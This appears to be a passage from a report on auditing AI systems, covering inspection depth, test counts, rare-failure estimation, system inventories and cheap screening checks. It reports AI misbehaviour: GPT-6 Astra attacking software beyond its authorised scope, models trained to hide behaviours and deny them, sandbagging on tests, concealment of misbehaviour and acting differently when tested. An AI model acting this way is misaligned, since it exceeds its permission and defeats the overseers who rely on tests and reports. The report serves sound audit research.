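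According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software outside the scope of its assignment. It completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

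An ordinary user would be unlikely to see this behaviour, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block it. The 29.2% rate was measured without those safeguards and doesn't show how often the public product misbehaves. Help Net Security reports no rate for the same test with them switched on, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards help.

OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. A buyer who read only one result would not know that the ranking depends on the test.

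### Auditors with different access to the same model

None of the cases so far isolates the effect of access. For that, researchers need to give auditors different access to the same models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses after each examination and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

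The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of examinations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when also given the best tool. With that tool, a second AI model wrote the openings of many varied texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. This required no access to the model's internals, but it could not be done through an ordinary chat window.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but one that altered the model's internal state to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or drew no conclusion from good evidence. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and kept each investigation short. A skilled person with several weeks might learn more from the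 same internal access.

An earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite had the opposite result. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the programming interface did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, its success does not show that the weights made the difference.

Goyal and colleagues separated these effects more carefully. In one experiment, they trained small programs to recognise lies told by four large language models. They gave the programs the text of each reply, then added the probabilities of its words, and then the model's internal calculations, one layer at a time. Adding the first layer made the crucial difference, and further layers helped little. More access did not always help the programs recognise kinds of lie that were absent from their training, but using a larger program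 did.

Auditors can also cite internal evidence without using it well. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares audit reports on 60 cases, written with different sets of evidence. Reports based on white-box evidence cited about 10 items each, and those based on black-box evidence cited about 4. When the researchers shuffled the white-box evidence so that it no longer matched what was relevant, the reports still cited almost 10. Reviewers found that combining both kinds of evidence made a report more useful in 17 cases, less useful in 3, and made no difference in the other 40. A long list of internal evidence therefore doesn't prove to a buyer that an inspection was thorough.

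### Models that behave differently when tested

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the system behaves the same way in real use. Suppose the shop's refund assistant makes forbidden promises in 2% of real conversations. If it does the same in tests, 200 test conversations have about a 98% chance of exposing the fault. But if it never makes such promises in conversations that look like tests, even 200,000 of those conversations will not expose the fault. Running more tests of the same kind makes the result more precise but no more relevant to real use.

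Models are especially likely to notice that a short test is a test, because the examiner has little time to make it realistic. A standard task with an invented company and unusually tidy files may be easy to recognise. The model may then behave differently without intending to deceive anyone. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI, the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra test was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. Its behaviour in the test could therefore have been better or worse than it would be in real use.

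Deeper access helps auditors only partly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately do worse in tests than they could. One team trained five models, some of which did this, and another team had to say which. The auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They were then allowed to train the models further, and after another 80 person-hours they had two right, which was still worse than guessing.

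The extra access did help, because training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that had been underperforming. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and deliberately trained the faults into the models, so their results do not give a detection rate for models in real use.

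Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem because it doesn't come from a test. OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found while monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company, including the model's attempts to conceal misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this question, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

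Help Net Security reports that AISI concluded past incidents also help evaluators design better tests. But they are little help in finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI calls finding those an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Few cases and few recorded costs

Only a handful of cases like these have been published, and most became public because someone found a problem. An evaluator who spends months confirming the result of a low-cost audit has much less to announce. The cases therefore show that closer inspection can overturn a result, but not how often it would. The two reviews of New York City's hiring audits have the same limitation. Experiments with planted faults avoid it, because the researchers also report their failures, but nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble those that arise by accident.

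Reports also usually omit how much time or money the extra depth took. OpenAI gives the number of engineers who reviewed each SWE-bench problem, but not their hours or pay, and METR gives neither time nor money for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, report 240 person-hours for five models.

In a later AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI reported a median cost per run of $168 for one model and $429 for the other. These figures cover only running the models. A buyer who wanted a similar test would also have to pay for building the network, which AISI did with help from a security company, and for analysing the results.

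## Choosing how many cases, versions and systems to test

Once an auditor has decided how deeply to inspect, she must choose how many cases (such as conversations or hiring decisions) to test, which versions and settings of a system to include, and which of an organisation's systems to examine. She can use statistics to work out how many cases she needs. Statistics help less with versions, and very little with systems that nobody has told her about.

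### What a clean run of tests proves

If an auditor runs 300 test conversations with a refund assistant and finds no forbidden promises, the assistant may never make them, or it may make them too rarely to appear in 300 conversations.

To find out how high the failure rate could still be, call the rate p. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

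(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would make a run with no failures even less likely, so she treats this value as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column below applies the limit to a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that the limit allows |
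|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests can't show that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences between models. Kim and colleagues calculate that in a million requests, a model that is 99.9% reliable fails about 1,000 times and one that is 99.999% reliable fails about 10 times. The less reliable model would still get through 300 tests without a failure about three times in four.

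If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The auditor can't drop that test and report 299 passes. If the shop repairs the fault, she needs a new set of tests, because the old results apply only to the assistant before the repair.

She can also use the formula in reverse, starting from the number of failures the buyer can tolerate. Suppose a shop has 2,000 conversations a month and can tolerate two forbidden promises, a rate of 0.1%. Supporting that rate takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. The shop has fewer conversations than that in a month, so it may do better to have someone read them all.

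### When the real limit is higher

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble real use. If the auditor writes 300 polite requests about one policy each, the limit she calculates applies only to requests of that kind. Suppose 5% of real customers ask about several policies at once, and the assistant fails a fifth of them. Its real failure rate is then at least 1%, and no number of single-policy tests will reveal these failures. Cen and Alur make the more general point that an auditor can't define a detection rate or a false-alarm rate without assuming something about where the test cases come from.

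The best remedy is usually to draw cases at random from recent logs, which requires outside-the-box access. Even then, customers may ask different things in December than they did last month. The cases must also be independent. If the auditor takes ten requests and rewords each 30 times, she may learn little more than she would from ten tests, and the limit after ten clean tests is 26%.

A grader, which in large tests is often another language model, also has to decide whether each reply is a failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the auditor sees failures at a rate of p/2, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, from 1% to 2% after 300 tests. In general, she divides the limit by the grader's detection rate. She can measure that rate by including replies she knows are bad among those being graded, much as AISI tested its cheating monitor on cases people had found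 by hand.

A small group can also have a much higher failure rate than the overall limit. If German speakers make up 1% of the assistant's customers, a random sample of 300 conversations contains about three in German. If all three pass, the limit on the failure rate for German speakers is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, so the assistant could be failing more than half of them. If the grader misses half of the failures, three passes set no limit, because an assistant that failed every German speaker would still have a 12.5% chance of passing all three tests.

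The auditor could raise the number of German conversations to 300 by testing 30,000 random conversations. Picking 300 German conversations directly takes far less testing, but she would need to report them separately.

### Representative and targeted tests

Representative tests contain each kind of case in the same proportion as real use, so auditors can use them to estimate the failure rate. In targeted testing, auditors pick cases where they expect failures. Adversarial testing is a form of targeted testing in which testers act as opponents and keep changing their approach until the system fails.

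Targeted testing finds more faults than random sampling for the same effort. Testers who suspect that the assistant gives in to customers' legal threats can try 50 such threats in an afternoon, while a random sample of 300 conversations might include none. Cen and Alur note that an auditor who chooses each new input based on earlier answers can raise her detection rate without raising her false-alarm rate.

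The share of targeted tests that fail does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Suppose testers get the system to make a forbidden promise in 60 of 200 conversations. That 30% depends on how good the testers are and how often they repeated an approach that had already worked. Real customers might make such a request once in 10,000 conversations. If all 200 attempts had failed, the result would not put an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample and a better tester might succeed on her first try. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that searching for bad inputs cannot justify confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically.

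New York City's child-services agency selects cases this way for its own quality reviews. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the agency has about 50,000 investigations a year and can review about 3,000. A machine-learning model ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child, and reviewers take those at the top. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but if they found paperwork gaps in, say, 20% of these investigations, the agency could not conclude that 20% of all its investigations had them. Staff may take more care over alarming cases, or have less time for paperwork in them.

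An auditor can use targeted results to help estimate the overall failure rate if she knows how much she over-sampled. Suppose six of her 300 German conversations fail, a rate of 2%. German speakers are 1% of customers, so failures in German add about 0.02 percentage points to the assistant's overall failure rate.

Which kind of test matters more depends on the claim. The buyer wants to know how often everyday mistakes happen, so the auditor needs representative cases for those. Targeted tests matter more for a claim that something never happens, such as the earlier one about cyberattacks. Many audits need both, and the auditor should not add the results together.

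### Estimating rare failures from few tests

Measuring the rate of a rare failure directly takes many tests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it with fewer. One approach is to modify the system so that the failure is more common, measure the rate, and use it to estimate the original system's rate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a small open model that writes code for checking a secret password-like token. Safe code takes the same time whether or not the token is nearly right, but the model occasionally writes a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Developers can train the model further to make this rarer, but 2,000 runs before that training and 2,000 after it typically produce no failures, so they don't reveal whether it helped. Showing that it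 did by direct testing takes a few hundred thousand runs.

Their method compares the probabilities that the models before and after safety training give to each possible next word. The difference shows which way the training pushed the model. They then push the opposite way, past the model from before the training, until the failure is common. In one illustration, 1,024 runs of this worsened model produced 124 failures. They use these failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes as the push gets stronger, and extend that trend back to the two original models.

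In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method can estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 graded runs. But the auditor needs both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which an ordinary customer can't get. The method also estimates only how often one specified failure occurs on given prompts, so it will not discover a failure that nobody thought to look for.

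*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a similar approach. The researchers create unsafe versions of a model, sample their answers, and weight each answer to correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it, as with the over-sampled German conversations. They report estimating harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct testing needed. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a small open model with a less safe variant and report needing 30 times fewer rollouts.

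An auditor without a less safe version of the model might use the method proposed in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). It samples only the original model, but regularly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for the failure. It identifies these answers from the model's internal state, so it also requires access to the internals.

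A different approach is to extrapolate from the worst test cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a model that refuses a request once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to it. They measure this chance, p, for every request in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

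When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem is likely to appear after launch, but too rough to certify a failure rate. For the single riskiest request, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the misuse forecasts on Anthropic models that are now old.

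They also assumed that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines what happens when this assumption fails. The forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. But they can be too low if real use includes a rare kind of request that often causes failures and the test set doesn't. An auditor who uses a statistical forecast therefore still has to think about which requests her test set lacks.

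*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating the rate of even rarer failures, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, on very small models. Some methods often estimated zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

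None of these methods is yet a standard service that a buyer can order. An auditor with only black-box access who wants an upper bound on the failure rate across all customer requests still has to use the 3/n formula and run many tests.

### Choosing among versions and settings

In practice, the refund assistant is many systems. Suppose the shop uses five languages, four sets of tools, three versions of the instructions, three filter settings and two language models, one of them a cheaper model for busy hours. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations. The auditor would need 108,000 conversations to run 300 tests on each.

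Many of these combinations may never occur, so she should first ask for logs showing which ones run and how often. If she then draws 300 conversations at random from all of them and finds no failures, that puts an upper limit of about 1% on the assistant's overall failure rate. The limit does not apply to each combination separately because, as with the German customers, the sample contains too few cases of a rarely used setting.

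She should test some combinations separately because of the actions they can take. The version that can issue refunds without approval should get its own 300 tests even if it handles few conversations, while a version that can only look up orders may need just a brief check.

For the rest, she can borrow pairwise testing from software engineering. Faults often appear when two settings are combined, for example when a filter that works well in English runs on Polish text. Here, 20 well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings at least once. With 15 conversations for each, she again has 300 tests. They are likely to reveal faults that occur often under a particular pair of settings, but they will miss rare faults and faults that need three settings at once. She also can't use them to estimate the overall fault rate, because she did not choose the combinations in proportion to their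 use.

Testing many versions also makes the result look better than it should if only the best one is reported. Suppose a shop writes ten versions of the instructions, each of which fails in 1% of conversations, and tests each version 300 times. There is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes without a failure. If the shop launches that version and reports only its result, the reader sees 300 clean tests and an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. The auditor should ask how many versions the shop tried and test the chosen one again on new cases.

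Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data across repeated audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Even with new questions each time, an auditor who runs many tests is likely to get some wrong results by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 20 independent tests of a sound system have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Because a deployed system's configuration can change over time, she should also record which version she tested and when. In 2025, for example, New York's child-services agency retrained its severe-harm model on newer cases, partly because policies and practices had changed, and extended it to another type of case.

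### Systems missing from the inventory

An organisation may have dozens of AI systems, and an auditor usually chooses among them from a list that the organisation provides. She can't select a system that is missing from the list, so her conclusion covers only the listed systems, however carefully she samples.

New York City shows how hard it is to get a complete list of AI systems in use. In August 2026, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published a follow-up to his office's 2023 audit of how the city governs its use of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports his finding that the city still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. The city relies on the agencies to report their own tools, and its risk assessments are "consultative or voluntary". According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's technology office had only partly carried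 out each of the three recommendations from 2023. The follow-up also found that there was still no agreed definition of AI, so two agencies with the same software could reasonably disagree about whether to report it.

The city publishes a partial list. A local law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports that the list had 86 tools from 19 agencies in 2025, up from 31 from 11 agencies in 2022. A spokesperson for the technology office pointed to the record number of tools when City & State asked about the Comptroller's findings. But the list may have grown because agencies use more tools, because they report more of those they already had, or both, and its length doesn't show how many are still missing.

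Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools, including the Department of Buildings, which the Comptroller's office had included in its 2023 audit. Reporting none can be correct, because the law covers only part of what people call AI. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation tells agencies to report a tool only if it analyses data with methods such as machine learning, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. An agency could use a chatbot every day for internal memos and still correctly report nothing. It could also wrongly decide that a tool's effect on the public is not material, and someone reading the list would not know about the mistake.

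An auditor can test a count of zero in the same way as a run of tests with no failures. Suppose she visits ten of the 39 agencies, chosen at random, and finds no unreported tools. She still can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that as many as eight of the 39 have some.

She can also build a second list from evidence that does not depend on the agencies' own reports, such as purchasing records, payments to software vendors, network traffic and public complaints. She can then compare the two lists to get a rough estimate of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that she finds 40 tools in the purchasing records that meet the city's definition, and only 20 of them are among the 86 on the official list. The official list would then seem to include about half of all such tools, which suggests a total of about 172. This estimate assumes that tools in the purchasing records are as likely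 as other tools to be on the official list. The true total could be higher, because a free chatbot that employees use without telling anyone would appear on neither list.

New York's City Council has passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. City & State reports that the office was due by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but City Hall had announced nothing more about its work.

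Even a complete list does not show which systems to examine, so the auditor should group the systems by the harm they could do before she samples any, and make sure that she examines the most dangerous group. For example, a list of city tools from City & State (2026) includes an app icon that a department made with a free version of Google's Gemini, and a tool that analyses photos and videos of idling cars and recommends to staff whether the idling was illegal. Each counts as one tool, but only a wrong answer from the second could lead to an unjustified penalty. The auditor should also note which systems share a vendor or an underlying model. Ten chatbots built on the same model may share a fault, so ten clean results from them are weaker evidence than ten from unrelated systems.

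## Using a cheap check to decide what to inspect thoroughly

Even an organisation with a complete list of its AI systems can rarely afford to inspect all of them thoroughly. It can run a cheap check on every system and thoroughly inspect only those the check flags. This usually finds more faults for the money, but nobody looks closely at the many systems that pass the cheap check.

### One budget spent two ways

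Suppose a company has 100 AI systems and $3 million to spend on finding a serious fault. Ten of the systems have the fault, but the company doesn't know this. A thorough inspection costs $300,000 and detects the fault in 90% of the systems that have it. The price is the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit, and the other figures are invented.

If the company spends everything on thorough inspections of randomly chosen systems, it can afford ten. On average, one of the ten has the fault, and inspectors find it 90% of the time. The company therefore finds 0.9 faults on average.

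Now suppose it starts with a cheap check of all 100 systems, at $7,500 each, or $750,000 in total. The check has a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average it flags 3 of the 10 faulty systems and 4.5 of the 90 sound ones. The remaining $2.25 million pays for 7.5 thorough inspections, just enough for the flagged systems. Inspectors confirm 2.7 faults, three times as many as before.

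The company finds more faults because it inspects only flagged systems, 40% of which have the fault, compared with 10% of all the systems. Each inspection is therefore four times as likely to find a fault, but the company can afford only three-quarters as many inspections, so it finds three times as many faults on average (4 × ¾ = 3). The gain would still be threefold if a thorough inspection cost $1 million, although the company would then confirm an average of only about 0.8 faults with the cheap check and 0.27 without it.

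These figures are averages. The check might flag five systems or ten, and the company can only buy whole inspections. If it can't afford to inspect every flagged system, it should start with those that could do the most harm.

The other 92.5 systems pass, and 7 of them have the fault. A system that passed therefore has a 7.6% probability of being faulty, compared with 10% before the check. As with the 200 shops earlier, the cheap check is useful for finding faults, but passing it is weak evidence that a system is free of the fault, because most of the faulty systems pass too.

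### How good the cheap check has to be

The table varies only the cheap check's detection rate. The company inspects the flagged systems first, then spends any remaining money inspecting randomly chosen systems that passed.

| Detection rate | Systems flagged | Share of flagged systems with the fault | Faults confirmed with $3 million | Probability of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 10% |
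| 30% | 7.5 | 40% | 2.7 | 7.6% |
| 60% | 10.5 | 57% | 3.9 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 67% | 4.5 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 14.4 | 69% | 4.6 | 0.1% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the check flags faulty and sound systems equally often, so the company wastes $750,000. But the detection rate has to be only about 8% for the check to pay for itself as a way of choosing what to inspect. Using a pass to certify a system requires a much better check. The detection rate has to reach 55% before a pass halves the probability of a fault, and about 91% before a pass lowers it to 1%.

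At the higher detection rates, the number of confirmed faults rises slowly because the company runs out of money for inspections. With a 90% detection rate, the check flags 13.5 systems and the company can inspect 7.5 of them. About four of the six that it can't inspect have the fault, so the company should find more money or switch those six off.

False alarms also make a check less useful. If the original check flagged 20% of sound systems instead of 5%, it would flag 21 systems, only 3 of which had the fault. The company would confirm 0.96 faults, hardly more than if it chose systems at random. A vendor who advertises a high detection rate should therefore have to state the false-alarm rate too.

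### Repeating the cheap check

Running the cheap check several times detects more faults only if the runs don't all miss the same ones. If one run detects 30% of faults and the misses are independent, meaning that a miss on one run makes a miss on the next no more likely, two runs detect 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If the check misses the same faults every time, two runs still detect 30%.

| Runs | Detection rate if misses are independent | If the check can reach only half of the faults | If it misses the same faults every time | False-alarm rate if false alarms are independent |
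|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% | 23% |

Which column applies depends on the fault. Suppose a refund assistant makes forbidden promises in 1% of conversations. A test of 36 conversations has about a 30% chance of exposing this, and a repeat test with 36 new conversations has the same chance. But a tester who can't see Finance's queue will miss the lie about Finance on every run.

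A second check of a different kind often adds more than repeating the first, because it may detect different faults. The company can test this by running both checks on systems that thorough inspections have already shown to be faulty. If each check detects 30% of these systems and their misses are independent, about 9% will be flagged by both. If the overlap is close to 30%, the checks are detecting mostly the same faults, and the company is paying for a second check that adds little.

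Even when misses are independent, repeating the check may not be the best use of the money. A second run on all 100 systems costs as much as 2.5 thorough inspections. The company would then have about 14 flagged systems and money to inspect five. Even if it started with the systems flagged twice, it would confirm about 2 faults instead of 2.7. In return, a pass would be somewhat more reassuring, because the probability of a fault would fall to 5.7% for a system that passed twice.

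### The faults that nobody sees

The company in the example can't calculate the 7.6%, because it doesn't know that ten systems have the fault. It knows only the results for the flagged systems, and those can be nearly the same in very different situations.

| Faulty systems among the 100 | Detection rate | Systems flagged | Faults confirmed if inspectors examine every flagged system | Faulty systems that pass | Probability of a fault after a pass |
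|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 7.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 7.5 | 2.7 | 7 | 7.6% |
| 30 | 10% | 6.5 | 2.7 | 27 | 29% |

The number of flagged systems varies by two or three by chance, so the company can't use it to tell these cases apart. A manager could honestly report that the check found faults and that inspectors confirmed them, without knowing whether the check had missed none or 27.

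Inspectors can reveal the difference with random rechecks, in which they thoroughly examine randomly chosen systems that passed the cheap check. The company's managers should not pick the systems, and the teams that run the systems should not know in advance which ones the inspectors will examine.

A few rechecks are not enough, however. In the original example, a recheck has a 7.6% chance of selecting a faulty system and a 90% chance of then finding the fault, or about 6.8% overall. Two rechecks would find a fault only about 13% of the time, so two clean rechecks are almost no evidence that the cheap check works. The company would need about ten rechecks for a 50% chance of finding one of the missed faults, and about 36, costing almost $11 million, for a 95% chance.

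Rechecks also use money that could pay for inspecting flagged systems. If the company moves two inspections from flagged systems to rechecks, on average it confirms about 0.7 fewer faults in the flagged systems and finds about 0.14 in the systems that passed. It accepts this loss to learn how much it can trust the cheap check.

Companies that use the same check can split the rechecking between them. Suppose 20 companies like this one do two rechecks each, and 3 of the 40 rechecks find a fault. After allowing for the faults that inspectors miss, about 8.3% of the passed systems are faulty, which is 7.7 per company. If each company also had 3 faulty systems among those flagged, the check's detection rate is roughly 3 ÷ (3 + 7.7), or 28%. Because the rechecks found so few faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. Even at 65%, the check would miss about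 a third of faulty systems, so a pass is not proof that a system has no faults.

A cheaper method is for the company to build 20 copies of its assistants with a known fault, mix them with sound ones, and see how many the check flags. Checking the 20 copies costs $150,000, half the price of a single thorough inspection, though someone also has to build them. This works for faults the company has thought of. The company still needs random rechecks to learn about other faults and whether accidental faults are harder to detect than planted ones.

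### When a cheap check can stand alone

A buyer can decide whether to rely on a pass by comparing the price of a thorough inspection with the harm that it would probably prevent. With the figures in the example, an inspection is worth buying if

0.9 × P(fault) × harm > $300,000

where P(fault) is the probability that the system has the fault and "harm" is the cost of leaving the fault in place. The 0.9 is the detection rate of the thorough inspection.

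For a system that nobody has checked, P(fault) is 10%, and inspection is worthwhile if the harm would exceed about $3.3 million. That threshold rises to about $4.4 million if the system passes the cheap check and falls to about $830,000 if the check flags it. A pass therefore changes the decision only for systems whose potential harm is between $3.3 million and $4.4 million. If the check detected 90% of faults, a pass would raise the threshold to about $29 million, and the check could replace inspection for many more systems.

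The calculation leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm, and it assumes that the buyer knows the check's detection rate. A fuller rule is that a cheap check may stand alone if all of these conditions hold:

- The harm from a missed fault is too small to justify the price of an inspection. The buyer should include the harm from every system that shares the fault, such as all the chatbots built on one model.
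- Someone has measured the check's detection rate for this kind of fault, and the first condition still holds at the low end of the plausible range. If nobody has measured it, the buyer should treat a pass as no evidence.
- Someone will notice the errors soon and can reverse them.

Suppose the shop that caps automatic refunds at $30 also compares refunds with its policy every month. Even if the assistant wrongly paid $30 in all 2,000 of a month's conversations, the shop would lose $60,000 before it noticed. A cheap check is enough here mostly because the cap and the monthly comparison limit the loss. The false promises about Finance are different because the shop might not find out about them for a year, although it could easily pay those customers once it did.

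A hospital tool that decides which scans a doctor reads first fails the last condition, because nobody can reverse a delayed cancer diagnosis. The hospital should not rely on a cheap check just because a fault seems unlikely. It needs to inspect the tool thoroughly or have a doctor read every scan promptly whatever the tool recommends.

A measured detection rate can also go out of date, for example when developers learn what the check contains. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they stop being valid. A buyer can ask anyone who quotes a detection rate to do the same.

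### Targeted and random inspections in Gujarat

The budget example assumes that the cheap check gives some information about which systems are faulty. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that tested how much a regulator gained from using similarly imperfect information. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose which plants to inspect. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra inspections at random.

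The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes an experiment covering 960 plants, half of them in the group with extra inspections. About half of the plants were also eligible for a separate experiment on auditors' honesty. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from, so they had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

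The extra inspections did little to improve compliance. In the final survey, 61% of pollution readings from plants in neither experiment's treatment group were within the legal limit. Extra inspections raised this share by about 4 percentage points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. They had no detectable effect on the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit, so any improvement was probably among plants already close to compliance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator chose itself.

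The regulator evidently knew something about which plants were dirty. In the final survey, Duflo and colleagues took their own pollution readings and did not show them to the regulator. Over the next year, plants with readings above five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants, against an average of 1.4. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the regulator's own recent readings, so the regulator seems to have used other signals too.

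To estimate how much this knowledge helped, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond. In the model, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers nonetheless describe the regulator's information as poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

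The threefold gain matches the one in the budget example only by coincidence. The Gujarat figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment and measures reductions in pollution, while the budget example counts faults found. Both show that even a poor signal can make inspections much more productive, so an AI buyer should use complaints, incident reports and the opinions of experienced staff, as well as test scores, to choose what to inspect.

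The quality of the signal also affects how widely to spread inspections. Duflo and colleagues simulated regulators who could observe 15%, 30% or 60% of the variation in pollution. With the least information, the best plan was to concentrate on the few plants that looked dirtiest. With more information, it was better to include moderately dirty plants, some of which could cut pollution cheaply. This result applies only partly to AI, because it depends on repair costs as well as on finding faults.

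Shortly before the final survey, the regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal limits. The letter had no significant effect, but its estimated effect on compliance, about 3 percentage points, was close to that of doubling the inspections, and both estimates were imprecise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that poorly targeted inspections work better than a letter.

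The Gujarat regulator deals with the same plants year after year and measures the same pollutants, so its staff can learn which plants to suspect. An AI auditor, however, may be seeing a system for the first time, and the company may replace it before the next visit. The auditor will often have weaker evidence about which systems to suspect, and so more reason to recheck systems at random.

### Tax audits by letter and in person

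Tax offices have both a cheap audit and a more thorough one. In a letter audit, the office writes to a taxpayer with questions about a few items. In a face-to-face audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer and usually looks at more of the return. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites average costs to the US tax agency of $564 for a letter audit and $6,418 for a face-to-face one. By 2023, the agency was doing about 85% of its audits of individuals by letter.

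Beer and colleagues studied how face-to-face audits and audits by letter affect the tax that people report afterwards. Their main analysis covers the 2014 returns of about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. Over 3,000 were audited face to face, almost 14,000 were audited by letter, and the rest were not audited. Because the tax agency picks returns that look risky, simply comparing audited and unaudited taxpayers would be misleading. The researchers therefore gave more weight to unaudited taxpayers who resembled the audited ones, based on more than 200 variables, including the agency's own risk score. They then compared how much each group's reported tax changed.

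| Type of audit | Change in reported tax if the audit began before the next year's return | Change if it began after the next year's return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Up 42% on average over two years | Up 21% |
| By letter | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

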